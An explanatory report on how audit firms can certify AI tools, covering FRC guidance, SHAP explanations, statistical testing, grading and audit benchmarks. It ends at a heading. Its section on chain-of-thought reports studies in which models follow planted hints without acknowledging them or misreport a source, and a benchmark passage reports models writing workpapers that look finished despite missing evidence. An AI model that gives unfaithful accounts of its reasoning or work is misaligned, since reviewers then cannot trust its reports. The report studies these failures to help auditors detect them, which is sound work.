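### Inherent opacity and supplier secrecy

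A firm may be unable to see a tool's logic because the supplier will not show it or because the model is too complex to read. A vendor could sell a readable depreciation script but refuse to release the code. The firm could not trace why the contract reader's language model interpreted a clause as it did, even if the developer handed over every parameter and training document.

Disclosure, or a report from an independent specialist who has seen the material, can overcome secrecy but cannot make a complex model readable. Either is still useful. For example, a firm that learns its journal model was trained only on data from retailers knows to test it on a bank's data before using it there.

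The FRC's 2026 guidance says that audit firms usually cannot obtain a language model's training data and may lack detailed information about the internal logic of components they buy. Under the guidance, neither limitation "inherently" precludes using a tool, but either may affect how much testing the firm should do, and output testing may matter more than it does for other tools. In November 2025, the IAASB listed as an issue to consider whether auditors must always understand a tool's logic or may sometimes just evaluate its outputs.

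Under the guidance, a certifier can still check the prompts that the designers wrote, the order of the steps, the sources the tool consults and any components that follow fixed rules. If the contract reader's prompt covers rights to cancel but omits rights to return, a reviewer can spot the gap before anyone runs a test. In the FRC's contract-selection example, a calculator combines weighted risk indicators into a score, and the certifying team works out which combinations would exceed the threshold. This is an ordinary logic review of part of the tool, but it cannot cover prompts that auditors write during an audit or how the language model interprets a contract.

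More testing is also an imperfect replacement for reading a tool's logic. The tester of the depreciation script could see from the code how many cases there were. With no such count for the contract reader, a certifier has to guess where it might fail. This is why the FRC suggests testing a diverse range of cases as well as the expected ones.

### Why secrecy falls hardest on smaller firms

Large audit firms tend to build more of their own tools, while smaller firms tend to buy them. According to the IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), suppliers typically limit what they disclose about how they developed a tool to protect their intellectual property, which affects smaller firms disproportionately. Leaders of those firms told the board they were reluctant to buy or license such tools because they wanted to avoid regulatory scrutiny. A small firm may therefore keep using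 a weaker manual procedure because it cannot document a better automated one.

Large firms still face some secrecy. A firm that builds its own contract reader can inspect its prompts and software, but it usually rents the language model from an outside developer. In *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit* (July 2025), the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), a professional body, noted that many firms were building on such models with limited access to information about their development and testing, and that independent assurance reports were not yet available. Such reports are the remedy that regulators most often suggest for secrecy.

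The remaining remedy, more testing, is also harder for a small firm. Assembling a few hundred contracts and having specialists establish the right answers costs about the same whether the firm uses the tool on ten audits or a thousand. The FRC's June 2025 guidance, *AI in audit*, makes some allowance for this. A firm that buys a tool need not obtain its full development history, and may use whatever information it can get to judge whether the tool is explainable enough. But the FRC would still expect the firm to document which versions the supplier supports, and whether, how and when the supplier will update the tool.

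### Explaining one score at a time

In its review of six firms, the FRC distinguishes interpretability, the ability to understand how a tool reached an output, from explainability, the ability to understand and explain why. In its June 2025 guidance, it asks for a level of explainability appropriate to the tool's purpose. It says that approximate, after-the-fact explanations, which relate a model's inputs to its outputs without describing its internal workings, may be enough.

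One such technique for the journal model is Shapley Additive Explanations, or SHAP. It uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a game among players who won them together. SHAP treats the features of a journal entry as the players and the amount by which they raise its score as the winnings.

Suppose the journal model gives a score of 0.80 to an entry for a large amount posted late at night. The score would be 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with only the large amount, and 0.20 with only the late posting. Together the two features add 0.70, but how much each adds depends on which comes first. The Shapley method calculates each feature's addition in every possible order and takes the average.

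| Order | Large amount adds | Late posting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Late posting first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The contributions of 0.40 and 0.30 add up to 0.70, the whole difference between 0.10 and 0.80. Both features mattered, and the amount mattered somewhat more. Knowing this, an auditor might next ask for the documents that support the amount and find out who was working that night.

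The score measures how unusual the entry is, and the contributions break that score down. Neither shows that the entry is wrong. A large bonus accrual posted at midnight during the year-end close may score high and still be entirely proper. If a manager hides a false sale among hundreds of similar genuine ones, the sale may get a low score and an accurate explanation of why it is low.

The contributions also do not reveal the model's logic. A second model could give a score of 0.10 with neither feature, 0.50 with only the large amount, 0.40 with only late posting and 0.80 with both. Its Shapley contributions for the midnight entry would also be 0.40 and 0.30. But the first model reacts mainly to the combination of features, while the second adds their separate effects. If the firm investigates every score above 0.45, only the second model would flag a large entry posted at noon. An auditor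 who saw only the explanations for the midnight entry could not tell the models apart.

To score an entry "without a large amount", the software has to substitute another amount, such as the ledger's average or a random selection of other entries' amounts, and the contributions change with that choice. The number of combinations doubles with each feature. Twenty features need more than a million scores, so software usually estimates the result.

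### When explanation methods disagree

A simpler method removes one feature at a time from the complete entry and records how far the score falls. In the first example, the score falls by 0.60 without the large amount and by 0.50 without late posting. These falls add up to 1.10, which is more than the score, because the method counts the effect of the combination twice.

The two methods can also disagree about which feature matters most. Suppose an unusual user or an unusual account alone raises a score from 0.10 to 0.75, both together raise it no further, and a Sunday posting always adds 0.05. An entry with all three features scores 0.80.

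| Feature | Shapley contribution | Fall in score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual user | 0.325 | 0 |
| Unusual account | 0.325 | 0 |
| Sunday posting | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing either the user or the account alone makes no difference because the other keeps the score high. An auditor with the Shapley figures would look into the user and the account, while an auditor with the other figures would ask about Sunday. Both sets of figures are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things about the same model.

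The FRC's June 2025 guidance names SHAP and Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), a technique that fits a simple formula to the model's scores for slightly altered versions of an entry. The guidance does not cover what to do if the two conflict. A firm should at least settle the method and the substitute values at certification, because a team that sees the results first could choose the explanation that is easiest to clear.

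### The FRC's journal-entry example

The June 2025 guidance describes an imaginary firm, XYZ LLP, that builds a journal-testing tool and uses it to audit a listed retailer, ABC PLC. The firm considers a statistical model that adapts to each ledger and a neural network trained on each client's own data. The FRC accepts either. With either model, the firm decides that auditors must be able to see which features made an entry stand out, and for the neural network it adds a technique such as SHAP or LIME.

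The firm then finds a weakness without reading the models' parameters. Both models flag entries that are unusual compared with the rest of the ledger, so they may miss transactions that a client consistently posts to the wrong accounts. The firm therefore adds rules, including a conventional one that flags suspicious combinations of accounts, and calibrates how much each should count towards an entry's overall risk. Certifiers can review any trained model this way, because knowing what a model detects is often enough to predict something it will miss.

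At ABC, the tool flags a group of journals because their amounts are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The team checks the amounts and finds them correct. The firm's method also requires the team to understand why it was reasonable for the model to flag the entries. Because correct amounts that look odd suggest that something may be wrong with the entries around them, the team examines other journals with the same description. It finds that the client recorded the descriptions of those other journals incorrectly, although the transactions are genuine. The team concludes that none of the journals is fraudulent and records why it believes the problem goes no further.

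The explanation was useful here because the team treated it as a lead and went back to the client's records. A score alone would have given them no reason to look at journals that the tool had not flagged. The example is constructed, so it shows how a firm could use explanations well but is not evidence of how often teams do.

The guidance also divides the paperwork between the firm's central records and the audit file.

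| Subject | Central records | Audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does, its objective and the type of technology | A brief description and how the tool contributes to the audit |
| Development | Choice of model, architecture, training, data sources and treatment of bias | Any configuration by the team, and the data or prompts it entered |
| Version | When the firm approved and retired each version | The version used, unless a control blocks all but the latest |
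| Suitability | Criteria for using the tool | The team's assessment against them, including whether the data are complete and accurate |
| Reliability | Governance, certification steps and tests | Evidence of approval, unless the firm has approved the tool for every audit |
| Explanation and use | How the firm made the tool explainable, and guidance on interpreting it | How the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work |

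The FRC expects more of this documentation to be held centrally as more audits use a tool. Splitting it between the centre and the audit file saves each team from copying out the description of a neural network it did not build. For the journal model, it would make sense to put the contributions for each flagged entry on the audit file too, since the team's choice of further work depends on them. The FRC lets teams judge whether to document every run of a tool or only the last. Documenting only the last run is not enough for the contract reader, because its output varies from run to run.

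### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model can produce an explanation in ordinary English, and many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests that a tool's output may include this chain of thought, with references to the information considered, so that auditors are less likely to misinterpret the result. A reader could easily mistake the chain of thought for a logic review, though the guidance does not present it as one.

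A model's written reasoning would serve as a record of its logic only if it were faithful, meaning that it reported what actually drove the answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

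Something similar could happen in an audit. Suppose a team gives the contract-reading tool last year's working paper as background, and the paper says that a customer has no right to return goods. The contract now has a clause granting that right, but the tool repeats last year's answer and supports it with three plausible sentences about the contract's wording. The reviewer would want to know that the answer came from last year's working paper.

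In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the best-known version of this test, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

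Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size did not explain the differences. Openness did not guarantee a good result either. Two OLMo models, whose developer publishes the data, code and parameters, scored 81.0 and 56.9 per cent.

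These rates depend heavily on the marking method. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the main judge and compared it with a method that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
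| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The first hint is the closest to last year's working paper, and models acknowledged it least often, according to the main judge. Some of those cases may be noise, because Young asked each question without a hint only once, and a model can change its answer between identical runs even at temperature zero. This matters most for the first hint, which changed the fewest answers of the five. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous definition of acknowledgement. A certification report should therefore not rely on a single rate from this research.

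Which text the auditor sees also matters. Reasoning models produce working notes, often called thinking tokens, and then a separate answer for the user. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases, such words appeared in the notes but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times without using a keyword in its final answers, although 93 per cent of its notes contained one. Keyword searches are crude, but differences in wording alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A firm that wants to use the chain of thought should therefore save the notes where it can get them, although several current commercial models return only a summary.

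Studies of other tasks are no more reassuring. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave commercial models medical questions with misleading hints. Claude followed the hints 80 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 74 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of the misleading cases, and the other two almost never did. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) is closer to contract reading because it asked models to report the content of a source. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning that its output departed from the content. Claude often argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then misreported it. Claude did this most on safety and social topics, which are much more likely to provoke it than an ordinary sales contract.

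*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested models without hints, by removing steps from their written reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. It found that fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary for most general-purpose models, whereas for OpenAI's o4-mini the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks. An unnecessary step may still be true, since a model might have reached an easy answer without it, but a reviewer cannot learn from that step why the model answered as it did.

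### How much weight stated reasoning can bear

The evidence is mixed. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the corresponding model without reasoning training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. This argument has some merit, because an explanation can leave out one influence and describe the others correctly. But if the omitted influence is last year's file, the omission is a problem for an auditor.

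Anthropic says that the stated reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, is a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour. This is the developer's own assessment, and it does not establish why the model behaves as it does, because a model's notes can accurately indicate what it will do next and still omit what prompted it.

The chain of thought is therefore more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. If the contract reader's notes refer to a 60-day notice period and the contract sets 30 days, the reviewer has found a real problem, but notes that look sensible give little evidence that the tool made no errors.

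For calculations, a firm can recover some readable logic. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, such as Python code, and a computer runs it to produce the answer. An auditor who asks the contract reader to spread a contract price over twelve months could then read the formula, just as a reviewer reads the depreciation script. The auditor would still have to check that the program does the right calculation with the right figures.

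### Citations that a reviewer can check

A reviewer can check a citation without knowing what went on inside the model. If the contract reader reports that a customer may cancel on 30 days' notice and cites clause 14.2, the reviewer can open the contract and read that clause, which then serves as the evidence. But nothing outside the model can confirm a statement in its chain of thought such as "I considered the termination provisions first".

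In the contract and board-minutes examples in the FRC's 2026 guidance, the firm divides each document into segments and gives each segment a stable identifier before the language model reads the document. The prompt then requires the model to cite the identifier for whatever it extracts. The FRC says this makes fabrication less likely and helps people review the output. The benefit to reviewers is easy to see. A reduction in fabrication is plausible, but the guidance gives no measurements, so a firm should count wrong citations in its own tests before relying on them.

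An automatic check like Suzuki's can catch an invented quotation, but a person still has to decide whether a genuine quotation supports the answer. Clause 14.2, for example, may grant a right to cancel only after the first year, or it may apply to a different product.

The June 2025 guidance gives firms a practical reason to prefer this approach. The FRC says that if an auditor checks all of a tool's outputs against the cited sources, it may be appropriate to document less about the tool, because the corroboration makes the team's use of AI less relevant. This may help small firms most, because they can read the client's contracts even though they may never learn how a supplier trained the model.

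Citations are much weaker evidence that the tool has missed nothing. Suppose a side letter lets the customer return everything, and the contract reader overlooks it. The output will not cite the letter, but every citation it does contain may be correct. In the FRC's contract-selection example, the team does not normally review the classification of each contract, so a contract that the tool wrongly classifies as low risk may never be read. To find out how often the tool makes such errors, the firm has to test it on contracts that someone has already read in full.

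## Testing outputs when there is no exact expected answer

Suppose a firm asks two specialists to read 60 sales contracts in full and list every price, delivery date, and right to cancel or return. A third specialist settles any differences. The firm then runs the contract-reading tool on the same contracts and compares its output with the final list.

This looks like the test that the FRC found in its review of six firms, which compares a tool's output with an expected output. For the depreciation script, a mismatch means the program contains an error, which a programmer can correct and then retest to confirm the fix. If the contract reader misses a right to return in one of the 60 contracts, the programmer has no equivalent line of code to correct. Instead, the firm has to estimate the tool's error rate from a sample.

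The expected answers are also less certain. Two accountants who apply the same depreciation formula will agree to the penny, but two specialists may disagree about whether a clause on defective goods counts as a right to return. The firm can recheck the expected answers wherever the tool's output differs from them. But if the tool and the specialists make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

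### How much a perfect score proves

If the tool misreads a contract with probability p, the probability that it reads n test contracts without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This assumes that the contracts are independent, meaning that an error on one makes an error on another neither more nor less likely, and representative, meaning that they come from the same mix as those the tool will read on audits.

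The firm can then ask how high p could be if a perfect score would still occur one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the tool makes no errors in the test, the firm can calculate p, the error rate at which a perfect score would occur 5 per cent of the time. Any higher error rate would produce a perfect score less often, so the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than p. A similar calculation gives the limit when the tool makes one error.

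| Contracts tested | Upper limit after no errors | Upper limit after one error |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A tool that reads all 60 test contracts correctly could still misread almost 490 contracts in a year if the firm's teams use it on 10,000. After a perfect score on n contracts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so halving it takes twice as many contracts, all of which specialists have to read.

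The terms in a contract share one scan, one layout and one drafter, and a bad scan can spoil all of them. Checking ten terms in each of 60 contracts therefore does not give the firm 600 independent test cases or justify lowering the limit to 0.5 per cent. Even the 60 contracts may amount to little more than one independent case if a single client wrote them all from one template. Running each contract five times does not produce 300 independent cases either, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same contracts.

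The limit is also unreliable if the tool's designers have already seen the test documents. In the FRC's 2026 example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the firm refines its prompts after early tests reveal deficiencies. This is sensible, but a perfect score on the same minutes afterwards would partly measure how well the designers had fitted the prompts to them, so the firm needs fresh documents for the final test.

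### Clients who were not in the test

Suppose all 60 contracts were typed documents in English from British retailers. The limit of 4.9 per cent then applies only to contracts of that sort. Testing another thousand retail contracts would still not show how well the tool handles scanned construction contracts in German.

A mixed sample can hide the same problem. If the firm tests 285 English contracts and 15 German ones and finds no errors, the limit on the overall error rate is about 1 per cent, as long as one contract in twenty is still German. For the German contracts alone, the limit is 18 per cent, which is the figure an audit team with a German client needs.

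Even a change in how figures are presented can affect a model's results. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models could detect an altered figure in the financial statements of large American companies. One model detected every altered set when the statements gave exact figures, but only 79 per cent when they gave rounded figures, as published accounts usually do. Rounding can hide a small discrepancy, so the model may not have reasoned any worse, but a firm that had tested it on exact figures would still have overestimated its performance on real accounts.

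The certification record should state which industries, languages and document formats the test covered. The firm can restrict the tool to those, or require teams to check more of its output when they use it on others.

### Rare errors in a large ledger

Average error rates are especially misleading for the journal model because improper entries are rare. Suppose that 100 of a ledger's 1,000,000 entries are improper, and that the model flags 90 per cent of the improper entries and 1 per cent of the proper ones.

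| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Proper | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9 per cent) are right. The model is 99.0 per cent accurate overall, but a model that flagged nothing would be 99.99 per cent accurate. A certifier therefore needs to know both the model's recall, the share of improper entries that it catches, and its precision, the share of its flags that are right.

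The model can still be useful despite its low precision. Its 10,089 flagged entries include 90 improper ones, whereas the team would expect to find one in a random sample of the same size. But at ten minutes per entry, the team would need about 1,700 hours to follow up every flag, so it would have to raise the threshold or add criteria to narrow them down. With a higher threshold, the model would probably miss more of the improper entries.

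False alarms are easier to discover than misses, because the audit team follows up the entries that the model flags but not the ones it doesn't. If the team examined 300 unflagged entries at random, it would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding any of the ten that the model had missed. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, it would have to examine about 256,000. A firm that judges the model by feedback from audit teams will therefore hear a lot about false alarms but very little about misses.

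Certifiers can test a model without an exact expected answer by planting improper entries in a copy of a ledger. If they plant 60 and the model flags them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses at most 4.9 per cent of entries of that sort. This result may not hold for other kinds of improper entry. Testers tend to plant the frauds they can imagine, and a model that flags unusual entries will do well if the planted ones look unusual. The set should therefore include false sales that closely resemble genuine ones.

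A tool that raises too many alarms can also score well on a test set with many planted errors. Panda's main comparison used 62 altered sets of statements and 43 clean ones, so a model that reported an error every time would have perfect recall and be right on 59 per cent of the sets. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model came close to doing this, flagging between 95 and 100 per cent of the clean sets. Panda's prompt included a checklist of relationships to examine, which may have made the models more likely to report errors. In one run the model flagged none of the clean sets, but with only 43 of them, the formula above still gives an upper limit of 6.7 per cent for the false-alarm rate.

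### Grading a summary

A tool that summarizes board minutes can't be tested against a list of correct answers, because two good summaries of the same meeting can differ. The certifier has to decide what a good summary must contain and then judge whether the tool's summary contains it.

The usual method is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), accounting experts wrote an average of 13.7 criteria for each of 160 tasks. Each criterion had to cover one fact or judgement, make sense by itself, test only what the task asked for, and concern the final answer, not the steps towards it. For a summary of board minutes, one criterion might be that it mentions the lawsuit the directors discussed in March, and another that it gives the amount claimed as £2 million.

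A rubric for grading summaries that lists only facts to include would reward very long summaries and miss invented statements. The rubric also needs to list what a summary must not say, such as that the board approved a settlement when it only discussed one. Even then, a summary with a perfect mark could have faults that the rubric's writers didn't think of.

Experts do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Benchek and colleagues had three experts independently mark 1,687 criteria, and all three agreed on 89.2 per cent. That is a good result, but the criteria were meant to be easy to interpret. Experts would probably disagree more about whether a summary gives the lawsuit enough emphasis. A firm should have its graders mark separately before they discuss the results, since otherwise it cannot know how much the score depends on who did the marking.

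### Language models as graders

Expert marking is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the grader. Benchek and colleagues compared ten graders with the majority vote of their three experts and chose DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which agreed with the experts on 97.1 per cent of the criteria. It passed 28 of the 867 criteria the experts marked as not met, and failed 21 of the 820 they marked as met.

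These errors nearly cancel in an average, but they matter more when the tool is good. Suppose a tool meets 990 of 1,000 criteria. At the same rates, the grader would correctly report about ten failures and wrongly report another 25. The tool would seem to fail three and a half times as often as it does, for the same reason that most of the journal model's flags are false alarms. A person could recheck the 35 reported failures fairly quickly. Wrongly passed criteria are harder to find, and the firm would also need to recheck a sample of the passes.

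The grader may also share the tool's blind spots, particularly if both run on the same language model. DeepSeek made none of the nine models that Benchek and colleagues ranked, which reduces this risk. A firm can reduce it further by using ordinary code wherever there is a definite answer. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used code to find and check particular spreadsheet cells, and passed the content to a language model when several valid layouts made the cells hard to locate.

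### Changing an input in a known way

Certifiers can test a tool without knowing the right answer in advance by changing the input and checking how the output changes, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. If they change a contract's notice period from 30 days to 60 and run the contract reader on both versions, the reported notice period should change to 60 days and the other terms should stay the same. If they delete the clause on returns, the right to return should disappear from the output. If they change only the customer's name, none of the extracted terms should change.

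The method also works for summaries. The certifier can add a paragraph to the minutes in which the directors discuss a breach of a loan agreement, then check whether the new summary mentions it. The certifier doesn't have to decide what an ideal summary of the whole meeting would look like. Because the tool's output normally varies between runs, the certifier should run each version of the minutes several times.

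Panda used a related method, starting with statements whose figures were consistent with one another and changing one figure in each by between 0.5 and 20 per cent. Some changes made a subtotal wrong, and others broke a link between statements, such as the match between closing cash in the cash flow statement and cash on the balance sheet. Because a program made each change, Panda knew the location and size of every error without asking an expert. He could also see whether a model missed small errors more often than large ones.

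In some cases in Panda's experiment, the program had altered a line that did not appear in the version the model received, so the model could not have found the error. Panda left those cases out of the main comparison. An audit firm also needs to check that its alterations reach the model, for example that a clause it has added to a contract is still there after the scan is converted to text. Otherwise it may blame the language model for a fault in another component.

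These tests can show that a tool is wrong, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is right. For example, a contract-reading tool that confuses the notice period for cancellation with the one for price changes will still pass if the tester changes both to 60 days. The tests therefore work best when the tool is also checked against contracts that specialists have read in full.

### Benchmarks of audit and accounting work

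A firm might avoid some of this work by using public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Several now cover auditing, but they differ greatly in what they test.

*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on three tasks, using 1,102 test cases based on company filings in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that computers can read it. On the first task, finding labels that a company had misused, the best model included a correct answer among its first 20 suggestions only 12.4 per cent of the time. On the second, GPT-4o correctly classified 91.8 per cent of errors in how items related to each other. On the third, which required models to extract a reported value and recalculate it, the best accuracy was 13.9 per cent.

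These scores are weak evidence about current tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest models in the test, are now several generations old. Wang and colleagues also limited each response to 512 tokens, which may have cut off models that write out long working. The best model's most common error on the calculation task was returning its answer in the wrong format. Conventional software can already find the errors in the test without a language model, because the correct answers came from messages generated by fixed validation rules.

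Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. They created records for six fictional manufacturing and staffing companies, with an average of 179 files per company, and gave 11 models 45 workpapers to complete. A workpaper is an auditor's record of the procedures, evidence and conclusions for one part of an audit. Each model attempted each workpaper eight times. The table shows six of the models.

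| Model | Criteria met | Workpapers with all criteria met | Workpapers with all criteria met in all eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 69.2% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.8% | 65.8% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | 91.1% | 47.2% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.0% | 43.6% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.0% | 28.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.9% | 27.5% | 18% |

The figures in the first two columns differ widely, although they describe the same work. Each workpaper has about ten criteria, so a model that meets 95.8 per cent of them would complete about 65 per cent of workpapers without a failure if its errors were independent. A supplier could truthfully advertise the higher figure, but audit teams need the lower one because they rely on whole workpapers.

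The last column shows that errors depend strongly on the task. If Claude Opus 5.5 had failed at random, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on about 5 per cent of workpapers. It actually succeeded in all eight on 44 per cent, so it did some workpapers reliably and failed others repeatedly. Across all 11 models, an average of 94.5 per cent of attempts met every criterion for checking that the journal entries were complete, compared with 7.6 per cent for revenue and 4.2 per cent for accounts receivable, the amounts that customers owe. An overall score would therefore be a poor guide to performance on any of these tasks.

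Changing one model's reasoning effort affected results slightly more than switching from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 23.6 per cent of attempts at its lowest reasoning effort and 71.1 per cent at its highest, while the average cost rose from $1.32 to $8.27. Its figures in the table come from the medium setting. A firm that certifies a tool at one setting but deploys it at a cheaper one has not tested the configuration its auditors will use.

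Auditors who examined the completed workpapers found that models sometimes looked only at the most obvious document, or relied on a report the client had prepared when a bank statement was available. When information that a procedure required was missing, a model might document work on whatever it did have instead of leaving the item open. This is a serious fault in an audit tool, because a reviewer is less likely to ask for the missing evidence when a workpaper looks finished than when it is blank.

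The benchmark leaves much untested. The models received the audit plan and the assessed risks, could not ask the client for anything, and worked with fairly orderly records. The graders skipped parts of workpapers where the fictional records were missing or faulty. Several of the researchers work for Modus Audit, which supported the study, so it would be useful for others to repeat it with the tasks and grading code that Huang and colleagues have published. The paper gives no overall accuracy figure for human auditors, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the models did better or worse than junior staff.

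Models scored much lower on Benchek and colleagues' APEX-Accounting, which covers bookkeeping and month-end work rather than auditing. Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4 per cent of criteria, and no model completed more than 2.6 per cent of tasks perfectly in all eight attempts. One likely reason for the gap is that FinancialAuditBench's templates set out the procedures, whereas APEX-Accounting's tasks leave out methods that a competent accountant would know. The models and grading also differed. Mercor and Ramp, the companies that built APEX-Accounting, keep most of its tasks private. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but also harder for an audit firm to judge whether the tasks resemble its own.

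Two other benchmarks test something closer to an auditor's scepticism. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real filings and American enforcement cases to test whether models can recognise misleading disclosures and types of fraud. It found that reasoning-oriented models did not consistently do better, though it did not test the largest open models or the newest commercial ones. The cases are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests 15 kinds of error in financial documents. Qwen3-8B, a small model run with its reasoning switched off, found 19 per cent of the errors overall, but the rate ranged from 1 to 43 per cent depending on the kind of error. A larger model would presumably do better, though its average could hide similar differences.

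These benchmarks can help a firm choose a model and predict where it may fail, but none of them tests whether a tool can extract every right to cancel or return from a set of sales contracts. The firm still has to test its own tool and prompts on contracts like its clients'.

### Testing for a use case

The FRC's 2026 guidance similarly assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use case, so approving the contract reader for choosing which contracts to test would not cover using it to extract prices for recalculating revenue. The firm decides how broadly to define the use case. A broad definition means fewer certifications, but each may take more work. The definition also determines which contracts the test sample should represent.

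The guidance suggests testing the tool on the ordinary cases the firm expects, edge cases, a diverse range of cases, and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. In its contract-selection example, the firm tests the tool on contracts from different sectors, with different terminology, and with many or few signs of risk. It also includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the tool will refer them to a person. The certifiers test each prompt separately and then the whole tool. Both tests are necessary because a tool that extracts the right clause 97 per cent of the time and evaluates it correctly 95 per cent of the time will get both steps right only about 92 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent.

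The firm should report results for the representative sample and the edge cases separately, because the sample gives an estimate of the error rate and the edge cases show where auditors should not use the tool. If the tool fails on 12 of 60 deliberately awkward contracts, that 20 per cent failure rate does not apply to ordinary work. Adding 240 easy contracts would lower the figure to about 4 per cent without improving the tool.

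### Can anyone check a tolerance without a number?

The FRC leaves the tolerance for deficiencies to professional judgement and sets no maximum error rate or minimum sample size. It expects the tolerance to depend on how auditors will use the output and how closely they will review it. In the board-minutes example, the firm does not require perfect accuracy because an auditor also reads the minutes. It would have tolerated fewer deficiencies without that check. In the contract-selection example, nobody routinely reviews each classification, so the FRC treats performance in testing as a good proxy for performance in use, which is reasonable only if the test contracts resemble the client's.

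There are good reasons not to set one acceptable error rate for every tool. A clumsy sentence and a missed side letter are both deficiencies, but only the missed side letter could lead to a material misstatement. The FRC also allows a firm to accept more errors from a tool if the procedure that uses it would still reduce audit risk further than the alternatives. For example, a tool that reads all 4,000 contracts with occasional mistakes may find more than people who read a sample of 40 perfectly.

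But a reviewer cannot easily check a tolerance that the firm never states as a number. The reviewer can confirm that the certifying team considered the errors and recorded its reasons, but not whether four errors in 60 contracts should have led the team to reject the tool. A team that has spent months building the tool may decide that four errors are acceptable, and might have decided the same about six. When the firm tests the next version, it will also have no agreed error rate above which it should withdraw the tool.

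Before it sees the test results, a firm can set the error rate it will tolerate. Auditors already do this when they sample a client's controls. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, they set a tolerable rate of deviation. Choosing the rate still takes judgement, but anyone can then compare the results with it. The firm can set a strict limit for missed cancellation rights and a looser one for poor wording. For a summary, it can set a limit on omissions of matters its experts consider essential.

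Suppose the firm decides that the contract reader may miss a right to return in at most 2 per cent of the contracts that contain one, and wants 95 per cent confidence that the tool meets this limit. It would have to test the tool on 149 such contracts with no misses, or on 236 with one miss. If only one contract in five contains a right to return, specialists would have to read about 745 randomly chosen contracts to find the 149. A firm that cannot test that many can still use the tool, but it should record the higher limit that its smaller test supports and plan the checks on each audit around that limit.

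## Recertification when models, data and clients change

Suppose a firm tests its contract reader on 300 contracts in September and approves it. The result applies only to that version of the tool and to contracts like those tested, and either may have changed by January. With conventional software, audit firms recertify a tool after a recorded change. If a programmer corrects the depreciation script to handle a machine bought and sold in the same year, the new code gets a version number and an entry in the change log. A tester then reruns the five original cases and runs a sixth for the corrected fault. If the log shows no change, the old certificate remains valid.

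### How the largest firms recertify

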